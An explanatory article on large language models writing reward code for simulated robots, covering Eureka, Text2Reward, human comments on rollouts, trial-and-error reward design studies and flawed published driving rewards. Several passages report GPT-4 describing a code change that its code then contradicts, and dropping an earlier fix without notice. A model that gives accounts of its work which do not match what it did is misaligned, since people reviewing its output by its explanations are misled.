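# Human correction of reward functions written by language models

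## Reward functions and how a language model writes them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a reward function gives it a number at each step, and training adjusts the agent to raise the total of these numbers. Somebody has to write the reward function, and training raises the total even if the function doesn't capture what its writer wanted.

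Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to write reward functions as short programs, called reward code, from a task description in plain English. A person can then correct the program, either by reading it or by watching the trained agent and saying what went wrong. Two important questions are how much human work this saves compared with writing rewards by hand, and whether people reliably notice when the code rewards something they didn't intend. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots, small groups of participants and models of the GPT-4 generation, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026.

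### States, actions and returns

At every step the environment is in some state $s$. For a robot, the state is usually the positions and velocities of its joints and of nearby objects. The agent picks an action $a$, such as a torque for each motor, and the environment moves to a new state. The rule for picking actions is called the policy, $\pi$, and in robotics it is nearly always a neural network. One run of a policy is a rollout, which people usually see as a video. The recorded sequence of states and actions is a trajectory.

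Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, give the standard statement of what training tries to do. It looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi; R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward function and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. The expectation averages over chance in the starting state, the environment and the policy's choices. Liu and colleagues add that $R$ is the only part of this objective specific to the task, and that it therefore determines the learned behaviour entirely. This slightly overstates its role, because the same reward function can produce quite different policies under different training settings. But a person does tell the agent what to do through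 $R$.

### Sparse and dense rewards

Suppose a robot hand has to bring a cube to within 3 centimetres of a mark on a table. Two possible reward functions for this task follow, with distances in metres.

```python
def sparse_reward(cube, goal):
    return 1.0 if norm(cube - goal) < 0.03 else 0.0

def dense_reward(hand, cube, goal, action):
    reach  = exp(-10 * norm(hand - cube))   # hand close to cube
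    place  = exp(-10 * norm(cube - goal))   # cube close to mark
    effort = norm(action)                   # size of the motor commands
    return reach + 2 * place - 0.01 * effort
```

The sparse version is almost impossible to misread, but it is hard to learn from. An untrained policy moves more or less at random, so it may never bring the cube to the mark, and it cannot improve while every reward is zero. The dense version gives a reward at every step. Each term in its sum is a reward component. The exponentials equal 1 at zero distance and fall towards 0 as the distance grows, so any movement in the right direction raises the reward a little. Adding such guidance is called reward shaping. *TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) defines a shaped dense reward as one that encourages the intermediate steps that lead to the goal, with a formula that can change from one stage of the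 task to the next.

The guidance terms let a policy earn reward without completing the task. If the cube starts 20 centimetres from the mark, a policy that rests the hand on the cube and never moves it earns about 1.27 per step out of a possible 3, leaving effort aside. One that carries the cube to 4 centimetres from the mark and holds it there earns 2.34, or 78% of the maximum, but scores zero on the sparse test. Neither does what the designer wanted, and training can settle on either. This gap between what a person wants and what the reward function rewards is called an intent mismatch. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that each added shaping component gives a policy something else to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to game because they have fewer such openings. The weights 2 and 0.01 in the example are guesses, as are the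 tens inside the exponentials. Designers who work by hand find such numbers by trial and error.

### The reward design problem

Two reward functions cannot be compared by the totals they hand out, since each uses its own scale. The comparison needs an outside measure of how well the trained policy did the task, and this is the fitness function, $F$. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, state the reward design problem as a tuple

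$$P = \langle M, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{A}_M, F \rangle$$

where $M$ is the world model (the states, the actions and the rule for moving between states), $\mathcal{R}$ is the space of possible reward functions, $\mathcal{A}_M$ is a learning algorithm that takes a reward function and returns a trained policy, and $F$ gives any policy a single score. The designer may submit policies to $F$ and see their scores. The goal is the reward function whose trained policy scores highest:

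$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$$

A language model that designs a reward function also receives a sentence describing the task, and it returns $R$ as code.

The best reward function $R$ for a learner can contain terms that the fitness function $F$ lacks. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), the source of the idea behind the tuple, showed this with a small simulation. An agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness went up by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, many beat every reward based on fitness alone, and all of those penalised thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered. The best value was 0.04, and only a narrow range around it worked well. Some rewards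 made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent neglected eating. Designing a reward function therefore requires finding good weights as well as the right terms.

### Eureka's automatic loop

Ma and colleagues, at NVIDIA and several American universities, built Eureka, the system that most later work starts from or uses as a comparison. It searches for $R^*$ by having GPT-4 write reward code, training policies on that code and feeding the results back to GPT-4, with no human involvement between start and finish.

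The prompt contains a one-line task description, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and source code from the simulator. A script trims that code to the part that defines what the agent can observe, which gives the model the names of the available variables. The remaining instructions are generic and require the function to use only variables from the environment and to return each reward component separately alongside the total. The prompt has no template and no example of a good reward for the task.

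GPT-4 then writes 16 candidates independently. Some of them crash, but in every environment the researchers tried, at least one of the first 16 ran. Each working candidate is used to train its own policy in IsaacGym, a simulator that runs on graphics processors and makes this kind of training up to a thousand times faster. $F$ scores the policies, and the candidate whose policy scores highest goes forward.

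A score alone doesn't show why a reward function worked or failed. Eureka adds a text summary, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection, listing the value of every component at regular points during training, along with the fitness score and the length of the episodes. In one humanoid run, the summary showed a speed component rising from 1 to about 200 while a posture component stayed near 3.3. The prompt advises GPT-4 to rescale, rewrite or delete a component that never changes, to rescale one that is much larger than the others, and to write a new function if the success rate stays near zero. GPT-4 receives the best candidate with its summary and writes 16 revisions, which may change a constant, change the form of a component or add a new component.

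One such cycle is a round. Eureka runs five rounds, keeping only the latest best code and its summary in the prompt. It runs this whole search five times from scratch and takes the best result, which means training up to 400 policies for one task. Each five-round search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. The feedback improves the results. When the researchers reduced the summary to the fitness score alone, the average result on the nine IsaacGym tasks fell by 28.6%, and drawing 32 first attempts gave worse rewards than two rounds of 16. The method still depends heavily on generating many candidates. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, found that the average candidate fails and that good ones appear only over several runs. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) raises a similar objection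 to the amount of training, since thousands of training updates follow each call to the language model.

Ma and colleagues print in full one revision from a task in which a simulated hand had to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4 proposed a penalty for large angular velocities, explaining that it would make the spinning more stable. The code subtracts $\exp(-10(\omega - 5))$ whenever the angular velocity $\omega$ exceeds 5. This quantity is close to 1 just above the threshold, has dropped below 0.01 by 5.5, and practically vanishes at higher speeds. The reward function therefore penalizes the agent for spinning the object slightly too fast but hardly penalizes it for spinning much too fast, which is nearly the reverse of GPT-4's description. The fitness score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 successes in a row, but each figure comes from a single training run, so the gain could be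 luck. Because $F$ counts successes and has no term for speed, the automatic loop could not detect the mismatch, though a person reading the code could have.

### The 2023 result and where it stands

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, from balancing a pole on a cart to opening a bottle with two hands. They compared its reward functions with the ones that came with the benchmarks, which active reinforcement-learning researchers had written. They report that Eureka's rewards outperformed the expert ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or exceeded the human level on all nine IsaacGym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the reported figure seems to include ties.

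The training settings favoured the experts in this comparison, because the benchmark's makers had tuned them to suit the human-written rewards. But Eureka could test hundreds of candidates against the same score that decided the winner. Still, the result shows that GPT-4 could write competitive reward code for simulated robots when someone supplied a good $F$.

Eureka is no longer the strongest method. In August 2026 Liu and colleagues reran it with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 17 tasks from the same two benchmarks and compared it with their own system, which keeps a pool of reward components and reuses the ones that worked. On a scale where the expert reward scores 1 and the sparse reward 0, their system averaged 3.29 on seven mostly single-robot tasks, against 2.14 for Eureka. On ten two-handed tasks their system averaged 0.71 and Eureka 0.66, though Eureka still had the highest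 mean on five of the ten. The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of method. When they replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, their system kept only 41% of its performance across three test tasks. Results from the GPT-4 era therefore probably understate how well current models write reward code.

### Where a person comes in

All of this requires a fitness function $F$. The benchmark supplied one as a line of code for each of its 29 tasks. For the running humanoid, it was the distance covered since the last step, and for a door, it was a yes-or-no test on the position of the handle. Many goals have no such function. Ma and colleagues give running with a natural gait as an example of a goal that is difficult to express as a fitness function. Distance covered is a poor substitute, since a policy can lurch forward at great speed. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024),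 in *ICPL*, likewise chose "making a humanoid jump like a real human" because people can recognise a human-like jump but nobody has a formula for one.

Cardenoso and Caarls point out that Eureka can refine a reward function but cannot define good performance for itself. They have the language model derive the metrics too, from a written description of the system and the goal, and they report results comparable to Eureka's or better. This removes the need to write $F$ by hand, but it makes both the score and the reward depend on a model's reading of the description. If that reading is wrong, a high score does not show that performance is good.

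A person can intervene at three points in Eureka's loop. One is between writing and training, when they can read the reward code and catch a mistake before a training run is wasted on it. The components usually have descriptive names, but the reader still needs to know some programming and work out what behaviour a formula will lead to. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, say that feedback written as code must compile, run and accurately reflect the original intent to be effective. A computer can test whether the code compiles and runs, but someone who knows the intent has to check that the code matches it.

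A person can also comment on a rollout after training. Xie and colleagues show the user a video of the current policy, the user writes what is wrong with it or what should change, and the language model revises the code. In their experiments, the person giving feedback saw the video and the learning curve but not the code, so the method requires no programming from the user. The comment replaces the table of component values used in the automatic loop. Ma and colleagues tried the same substitution to improve the humanoid's gait.

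The remaining place for human correction is the selection step, where a person chooses among rollouts. Yu and colleagues train several policies per round and ask a person to pick the best and worst videos, so that human judgement replaces the ranking by $F$. Human effort here is usually measured in queries, each being one person's comparison of two videos or trajectories. Because people are slow and expensive, many experiments instead compute the choice from a known score. These proxy preferences are noiseless and always consistent, so they make an easier test than real people's choices.

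## Designing a reward by hand

Designers usually write reward functions by hand through trial and error. They write a weighted sum of terms, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does, change the terms or the weights, and train again. In the cube example, resting the hand on the cube earns 1.27 out of a possible 3. A designer who sees the policy doing this might raise the weight on placing the cube from 2 to 6. Resting the hand then earns 1.81 out of 7, or 26% of the maximum instead of 42%, so the policy has more to gain from moving the cube. But the penalty for effort is now small compared with the reward for placing, so the arm may start to jerk, and the designer then has to adjust that weight too. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes the same problem across environments, where a change that corrects a robot's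 behaviour in one environment breaks it in another.

### How common trial and error is

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error. Fifteen had started from someone else's reward function, and 18 had judged their rewards by watching the trained agent. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving, and seven because it had found a loophole. People who design rewards by hand therefore already watch the agent and work out what is wrong with its reward, and a language model mainly takes over the rewriting.

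Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, got a similar answer by writing to researchers who had applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars. Eight groups described how they had designed their rewards, and all had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum and adjusted the weights or revised the terms until the car learned to drive acceptably. Both samples are small.

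### Thirty experts in a grid world

To see how experts do this, Booth and colleagues gave 30 of them an hour each with Hungry-Thirsty, a version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water simulation. As before, a thirsty agent cannot eat, and the score is the number of steps without hunger. In this version the agent lives for only 200 steps, and at each step it can move, eat or drink. A meal removes hunger for one step, and an agent that isn't thirsty has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

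The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, and 12 master's students or advanced undergraduates from four American research universities. Passing a thorough course on reinforcement learning was enough to qualify as an "expert", so their experience varied widely. Each participant chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. They could train several agents, watch them move and see a plot of the true score before submitting their best configuration. The first 12 struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the remaining 18 a four-by-four one.

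Almost all participants (97%) added shaping, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the score itself as the reward. This would have been an easy reward to write, as it gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward function by computing an approximately optimal policy for it, rather than relying on the participants' training runs. They then tested whether that policy avoided hunger as well as the best policy for the true score. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions passed. With them in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16 (53%) were invalid, meaning that even a perfect learner would have failed the task.

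Participants had only an hour, and the errors were easy to miss. Food and water moved to random corners with each new agent, and only a third of the possible placements put them in opposite corners. Participants tried about four reward functions each, so many may never have seen their final choice fail. But they had an exact score, which a designer who wants a natural-looking gait doesn't have.

### Rating states one at a time

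The main cause of the invalid rewards was that most participants (83%) ranked the four states from worst to best and gave each a number to match. One participant, P25, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being only hungry was better than being only thirsty. This ranking is reasonable for single moments, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over many steps, so it also matters how long the agent can stay in each state and which states it must pass through to get there.

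| Reward per step | Hungry, thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Not hungry, thirsty | Not hungry, not thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |
| P23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose that food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance on the small grid. An agent can stand at the water and keep drinking, and P25's reward function gives it 0.3 per step for this. Or it can go and eat. If it is lucky enough to reach the food before it gets thirsty, it will eat ten times on average, with thirst returning on the tenth, and must then walk nine steps back and drink. The round trip takes 29 steps. Ignoring the discount factor, it earns

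$$9(0.3) + 9(1) - 0.35 - 9(1) + 0.3 = 2.65$$

The terms are the walk to the food, nine meals without thirst, the tenth meal, the thirsty walk back and the drink. Standing at the water for the same 29 steps earns 8.7. Booth and colleagues likewise found that the optimal policy for P25's reward was to drink forever.

P23's case is a closer call. P23 had described this problem aloud, saying that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would "accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". Yet the function P23 submitted gives 0.5 in that state. With food nine steps away, staying at the water earns 14.5, more than the 14.05 from the lucky round trip. With food three steps away, a round trip of 17 steps earns 11.35 and staying earns 8.5, so the agent goes and eats. Whether the same four numbers work therefore depends on the layout, and nobody could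 tell this from the ranking of the states.

Only 30% of the participants mentioned rewards adding up over time. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) later used some of the participants' reward functions to study how well practitioners choose between given reward functions.

### Overfitting to one learning algorithm

A reward function can be valid and still work well only with the learning algorithm its designer happened to use. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. In the notation of the reward design problem, a reward $R_1$ is overfit to a learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}_1$ if there is another reward $R_2$ for which

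$$F(\mathcal{A}_1(R_1)) > F(\mathcal{A}_1(R_2)) \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[F(\mathcal{A}(R_1))] < \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[F(\mathcal{A}(R_2))]$$

The expectation is an average over all the algorithms and settings that someone might use. Trial and error encourages overfitting because the designer keeps whatever scores well in the one set-up they test.

Booth and colleagues measured the problem by giving each of the four Hungry-Thirsty states one of nine values between −1 and 1. They dropped combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each function with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the return of every action in every state, and repeated this with different settings. They ranked the functions by true score under each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which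 is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between those for two learning rates, which control how far each update moves the estimates. For 107 reward functions that participants had tried, they also compared the rankings under Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms, DDQN, A2C and PPO. Tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 across the six pairs of algorithms.

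Noise pushes tau towards zero, and each reward function had only ten runs, so the real agreement is probably somewhat higher. But the most extreme differences persisted in new runs. One reward function gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for everything else. Over 1,000 new runs per setting, agents trained on it averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, and about 13,000 at 0.99. Another function had scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C in the first ten runs. In 30 new runs the gap shrank, but the averages were still about 139,000 and 15,000.

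Some reward functions did work well in more than one setting. The best one at a discount factor of 0.99 gave 0.5 for not being hungry and −0.05 for being hungry, and ignored thirst. In the 1,000-run tests, it also did at least as well as the reward functions that had come first at discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5, though it fell behind when the learning rate changed. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 reward functions was the true score itself. Staying close to the true score may protect against some overfitting, although the experiments weren't designed to test this.

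The participants overfit their rewards as well. Twenty-two of them had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid at least on the easy layouts. For 15 of these (68%), a function they had discarded beat their final choice by a wide margin on at least one of the three neural-network algorithms. P20, for example, discarded a function that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. This criterion for overfitting is easy to meet, because a loss on a single algorithm counts even if the participant never used it. When the researchers averaged over all three algorithms instead, the share fell to 11 of 24, or 46%. An automatic search like Eureka's can overfit in the same way, since it scores every candidate with a single training set-up.

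### Errors in published driving rewards

Hungry-Thirsty is a toy problem, but Knox and colleagues found serious errors in published work too. They studied the reward functions of ten papers on self-driving in detail and could estimate the total reward for nine. Seven of the nine gave a higher total to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked, though one of the seven was for a racing game, where safety matters less.

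One of the seven came with CARLA, a driving simulator. The car gains 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It loses 2 for moving entirely into the wrong lane and, on Knox and colleagues' reading, 0.00002 for total collision damage. Suppose a car on a one-kilometre route reaches 60 km/h and then crashes at the halfway point in the wrong lane. Its total is

$$500 + 0.05 \times 60 - 0.00002 - 2 \approx 501$$

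while a parked car gets 0. A completed trip is worth 1,003, so a car that can drive well still has a reason not to crash. The trouble comes with a car that can't, because this reward makes reckless driving better than not driving at all. Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions favoured driving over staying parked as long as the car covered about one kilometre per collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States crash about 2,000 times less often than that.

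All of these papers had passed peer review, and their authors had presumably watched plenty of driving. Knox and colleagues suggest that trial and error tends to remove the catastrophic loopholes, because the designer sees them and adjusts the reward. Subtler loopholes are harder to notice in an agent's behaviour. Knox and colleagues consider trial and error appropriate for two purposes: tuning guidance terms that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, and revising the reward when watching an agent changes the designer's understanding of the task.

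### How long manual design takes

Nobody seems to have measured how long an expert needs to design a reward function for a real robot task. Booth and colleagues fixed the time at an hour, and training took up much of it. On their own machine, one full training run with a neural-network algorithm took between three and nine minutes.

Ratner and colleagues timed people on a narrower task, setting the weights of a reward with sliders. Thirty online workers did this for a grid world and 60 for a simulated robot arm. On average, designing a separate reward for each environment and letting an algorithm combine them took 51.4% less time than designing one reward for all environments at once. The times don't include training agents, because a planner computed the robot's path directly from the weights, or deciding what the robot should do, because the workers had a target path to match.

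In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a PhD, to tune eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The reward was meant to agree with an expert's choices between pairs of recorded landings. Five participants saw only the total reward of each recording, and they changed the weights 50 times on average. Agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts, compared with 100% for agents trained on the game's own reward function. The other six participants also saw a score for how well their weights matched the expert's choices. They made 44 changes on average, and their agents succeeded 63% of the time. Because the groups were so small, their success rates are very uncertain, with standard errors of almost 20 percentage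 points.

The participants trained no agents during these sessions, because Muslimani and colleagues judged that training would take too long for an interactive study. In ordinary trial and error, each change the designer tests also requires a training run. Training is mostly computer time, so the whole process can take far more hours than a person spends working on it.

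## Turning a written comment into revised reward code

In 2023, Xie et al. and Ma et al. each had GPT-4 revise reward code in response to comments the researchers wrote themselves. In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024), Liang, Xia et al. had 35 people from outside research and engineering write the comments, and Google's PaLM 2 revised the code.

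### One comment, step by step

Xie and colleagues print the whole exchange for the Stack Cube task, in which a simulated robot arm has to pick up cube A, put it on cube B and let go. They told GPT-4 that the task is finished when cube A rests on cube B and the gripper isn't holding it. GPT-4's first reward function gave up to 1 per step for moving the gripper to cube A, 1 for grasping it, and up to 1 for bringing it to the top of cube B. Once the stack was complete, it gave a flat 5 instead.

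After training, the person giving feedback saw a video of the policy and a plot of its success rate over the course of training. They wrote a short description of what happened (the robot stacked the cube but did not release it) and a short correction (the robot should release the cube after stacking it). Both texts went into the next prompt, along with the old code and an instruction to reconsider "which steps are missed or wrong". GPT-4 then wrote a complete new function.

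Before training, a Python interpreter runs the new code. If there is an error, GPT-4 receives the message and tries again. Xie and colleagues checked 200 functions written without this step and found errors in about one in ten, most often a variable that didn't exist or that belonged to a different kind of object. The step brought the error rate close to zero. But it only catches code that crashes, so a function that runs but rewards the wrong behaviour still goes to training.

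The table shows the agent's approximate reward per step before and after the revision, assuming the gripper is at the centre of cube A whenever it holds the cube.

| Situation | First version | After the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Cube held just short of its place | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Cube in place, held, still moving | 3 | 0 |
| Cube in place, held, at rest | 3 | 5 |
| Cube in place, released, at rest | 5 | 10 |

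The first version of the reward function already gave a higher reward for releasing the cube than for holding it. But if a policy that had learned to hold the cube in place opened the gripper and the cube slid off, its reward would fall from 3 to about 1, so training could easily settle on holding. The comment repeated a requirement that was already in both the instruction and the code. The new information was that the policy hadn't learned it, and GPT-4 responded by widening the gap between the rewards for holding and releasing from 2 to 5.

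The revision also had two flaws. First, GPT-4 added a line meant to give 3 for releasing the cube and take away 3 for holding it, but put it inside a block that runs only while the gripper holds the cube, so the agent can lose the 3 but never earn it. The second flaw is the drop from 2.9 to 0 when the cube arrives still moving, which discourages the last centimetres of the movement. Neither would be visible in a video, except perhaps as unreliable behaviour.

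After retraining, the robot sometimes completed the task and sometimes failed. In the second comment, the person giving feedback reported this and asked GPT-4 to "write denser reward to complete the task more stably". Someone without training in reinforcement learning would be unlikely to write this, and it doesn't identify any fault in the movement. GPT-4 had to guess what was missing and added several components. One gives the agent extra reward for holding the cube before it is at rest in its place. Another rewards an empty gripper for approaching the top of cube B while cube A is still somewhere else, although the gripper has no reason to go there without cube A. GPT-4 also added another release bonus that the agent can never earn.

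### How much the comments helped

Xie and colleagues gave two rounds of comments on six first drafts of reward code for Stack Cube. GPT-4 had written three of the drafts with expert reward code for a similar task in its prompt (few-shot) and three without it (zero-shot). After the few-shot drafts were revised, the success rate rose from zero to nearly one, and the policies learned faster. The zero-shot drafts improved much less.

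The structure of the code may explain this. On other cube tasks, Xie and colleagues found that few-shot code divided the task into stages, such as approaching, grasping and lifting, with a condition for entering each stage, while zero-shot code added all the terms together. A comment such as "release the cube after stacking it" is easy to turn into another stage but harder to express as another term in a sum. If this is right, a comment works best on code that is already close to correct.

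It is unclear how much of the gain came from the comments. Xie and colleagues did not have GPT-4 revise the code without comments for comparison, and a second or third attempt might have helped anyway. They also wrote the comments themselves, using only the video and the learning curve, as a user without programming skills would have to, but they knew how reward functions work and what feedback would help GPT-4. Each comment took a long time to test because training one policy on this benchmark took between half an hour and ten hours on a machine with a single graphics processor.

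Comments can also settle what an instruction left open. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a reward function that would make the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, lie down. The instruction didn't specify which side should face up, and the robot learned to lie in an orientation the user didn't want. The user then wrote that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up". Literally, both phrases describe the same position, since a torso with its top facing down has its bottom facing up. GPT-4 still wrote a reward function that trained the robot to lie the way the user wanted.

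This is only one case, but the feedback differs from the first comment on Stack Cube because the person supplied information that GPT-4 had no way of knowing. A score based on the original instruction wouldn't have revealed the problem. Xie and colleagues counted 98 of 100 rollouts as successes when they judged a lie-down policy trained without feedback.

### Four comments on a running humanoid

To improve the gait of Eureka's running humanoid, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary GPT-4 received after each round with a person's comment. They also had GPT-4 write one reward function per round instead of 16. They kept the comments as colloquial as possible so that writing them would not require expertise.

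The first reward function rewarded a humanoid for forward speed and penalized it for energy use, joints at their limits and falling over. The humanoid learned to move forward in squat jumps. The first comment described this and asked for running instead. GPT-4 then added a reward for a difference between the legs, a penalty for having both feet off the ground and a bonus for an upright torso.

The humanoid now alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, and in the second comment, the human compared this to a duck walk. GPT-4 doubled the weight on the upright bonus, added a bonus for height and set the reward to −1 whenever the torso was below a certain height. The next policy hopped forward on one foot. In response to the third comment, GPT-4 added penalties for using the legs unequally and for rotating quickly. Its response also described a larger upright bonus, but the weight stayed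 at 2.

In the fourth comment, which was about the code, the commenter pointed out that GPT-4 had removed the penalty for a low torso and asked for it back. GPT-4 apologised and restored it. The table shows each component across the five versions.

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, energy, joint limits, falling | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Difference between the legs | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
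| Penalty for both feet off the ground | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weight of the upright bonus | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Penalty for a low torso | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| Bonus for height | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Penalty for unequal use of the legs | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Penalty for fast rotation | – | – | – | yes | yes |

GPT-4 had dropped two components in the fourth version. The person noticed the missing penalty but did not mention the height bonus, and GPT-4 never restored it. Both components were meant to prevent the duck walk, so losing the bonus may not have mattered much once the penalty was back.

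The person who wrote the fourth comment must have compared the new code with the old, or at least the short summaries that GPT-4 wrote under each version. The low-torso penalty appears in the summary of the third version but not the fourth. Someone who had only watched videos of the humanoid would not have known that the penalty existed. If the duck walk had returned, they would have had to report it again and wait for another training run.

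GPT-4 probably dropped the penalty because it rewrote the whole function in every round, and no part of the loop checked that earlier fixes were still there. Missing context doesn't explain the loss, because the third version of the code was in the prompt when GPT-4 wrote the fourth. The earlier messages also seem to have stayed in the conversation, since GPT-4 later restored the penalty with exactly the same threshold and cited the duck walk as the reason. One transcript cannot show how often this happens, and newer models may do it less.

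Reading GPT-4's explanation instead of the code carries its own risk, as another of Ma and colleagues' examples shows. Here they started Eureka from a human-written reward function for throwing an object from one hand to the other. With $d$ for the object's distance from its target and $\theta$ for the error in its rotation, the human reward was

$$e^{-10d - 0.2\theta}$$

The component values showed that the rotation error hardly changed during training. GPT-4 wrote that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and keep the distance part as it was. Its new reward was

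$$e^{-12.5d - 0.1\theta}$$

GPT-4 halved the coefficient for rotation, the opposite of the first change it had described, and increased the one for distance, which contradicted the second. The success rate still rose from 33% to 64%. This revision followed an automatic summary, but a similar mismatch could mislead a person who comments on videos and trusts the model's explanations.

Ma and colleagues showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with human comments and one of the best humanoid from the automatic loop. The students had not worked on the project, and their familiarity with reinforcement learning varied widely. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran a bit slower. Ma and colleagues also describe its gait as safer and more stable.

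The fitness function for this task measures only the distance covered, so it would have ranked the two policies in the opposite order from the students. Reaching the gait they preferred took five reward functions and four comments, whereas the automatic search can train up to 400 policies. Because the students judged only one pair of videos, their votes are good evidence about those two policies but weaker evidence about the method.

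### Training a model to need fewer corrections

In both of these systems, GPT-4 learned nothing lasting from the comments. Liang and colleagues at Google DeepMind recorded people's conversations with a language model about robot tasks and trained the model on them so that it would need fewer corrections.

They also removed the wait for reinforcement learning by using a planner. It searches in a simulator for a sequence of actions that earns a high total reward under the code, and keeps replanning as the robot moves. New code therefore changes the robot's behaviour at once. The median turn of conversation took 56 seconds, including the model's reply, and people spent most of that time watching the robot. The planner needed machines with 128 processor cores to run this fast.

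The code is simpler than Eureka's, because the model mostly calls functions that the researchers wrote in advance. To bring a red and a green object together, for example, it can call one function that rewards the hand for reaching the red object and another that rewards a small distance between the two objects, and give each reward a weight. The model can also chain several rewards and set a condition for moving from one to the next.

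The 35 users taught 78 tasks to five simulated robots, including a robot dog that had to sit and give a high five and a three-fingered hand that had to insert a plug. Of the 29 users who gave details about themselves, none rated their familiarity with machine-learning models above 3 out of 5. The researchers asked users to comment on the robot's behaviour and leave the code alone. Users had up to seven rounds of feedback per session, then marked the session as a success or a failure based on what the robot did.

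Liang and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S, a small version of PaLM 2, on 299 successful sessions covering 51 of the tasks, together with paraphrases of the users' messages. They wrote each session as a sequence

$$[P, h_0, c_0, h_1, c_1, \dots, h_T, c_T, r]$$

where $P$ is the description of the robot and its functions, each $h$ is a message from the user, each $c$ is the code that the model wrote in reply, and $r$ marks success. The model learned to continue a session from any point, which means predicting the user's future comments as well as its own code. When a real user writes something, the model generates eight possible continuations of the conversation. It picks the one that reaches success in the fewest turns and sends the first piece of code from it. After the user's next message it does this again. Planners for robots work in the same way, by looking several steps ahead, taking one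 step and replanning, and the method's name comes from one such technique, model predictive control.

The researchers compared this full-conversation version with a simpler one that learned to produce the final code of a session directly. They also tested the original model with similar past examples added to its prompt. Users didn't know which model they were talking to. The results below are for the 27 tasks that were not in the training data.

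| Model | Success in the end | Success at first instruction | Success after a failed first attempt | Turns per successful session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PaLM 2-S | 39.4% | 17.5% | 27% | 2.4 |
| With past examples in the prompt | 51.9% | 27.9% | 33% | 2.0 |
| Trained on final code | 59.4% | 41.7% | 31% | 1.6 |
| Trained on full conversations | 66.3% | 34.8% | 48% | 1.9 |

The average number of corrections per successful session fell from 1.4 to 0.9. Liang and colleagues report this as a fall from 2.4 to 1.9 corrections, but their count includes the first instruction. Part of the fall came from better first attempts that needed no correction.

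The fourth column, calculated from the other published figures, isolates the effect of the comments by giving the share of sessions that succeeded after the first attempt failed. Comments led to success in about a quarter of these sessions with the original model and almost half with the model trained on full conversations. Training on final code improved the first attempt the most but made comments only slightly more effective, presumably because the training data didn't show how corrections change the code. Each model had about 350 sessions, roughly a third of them on unseen tasks. The gain over the original model is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 66.3% and 59.4% could be.

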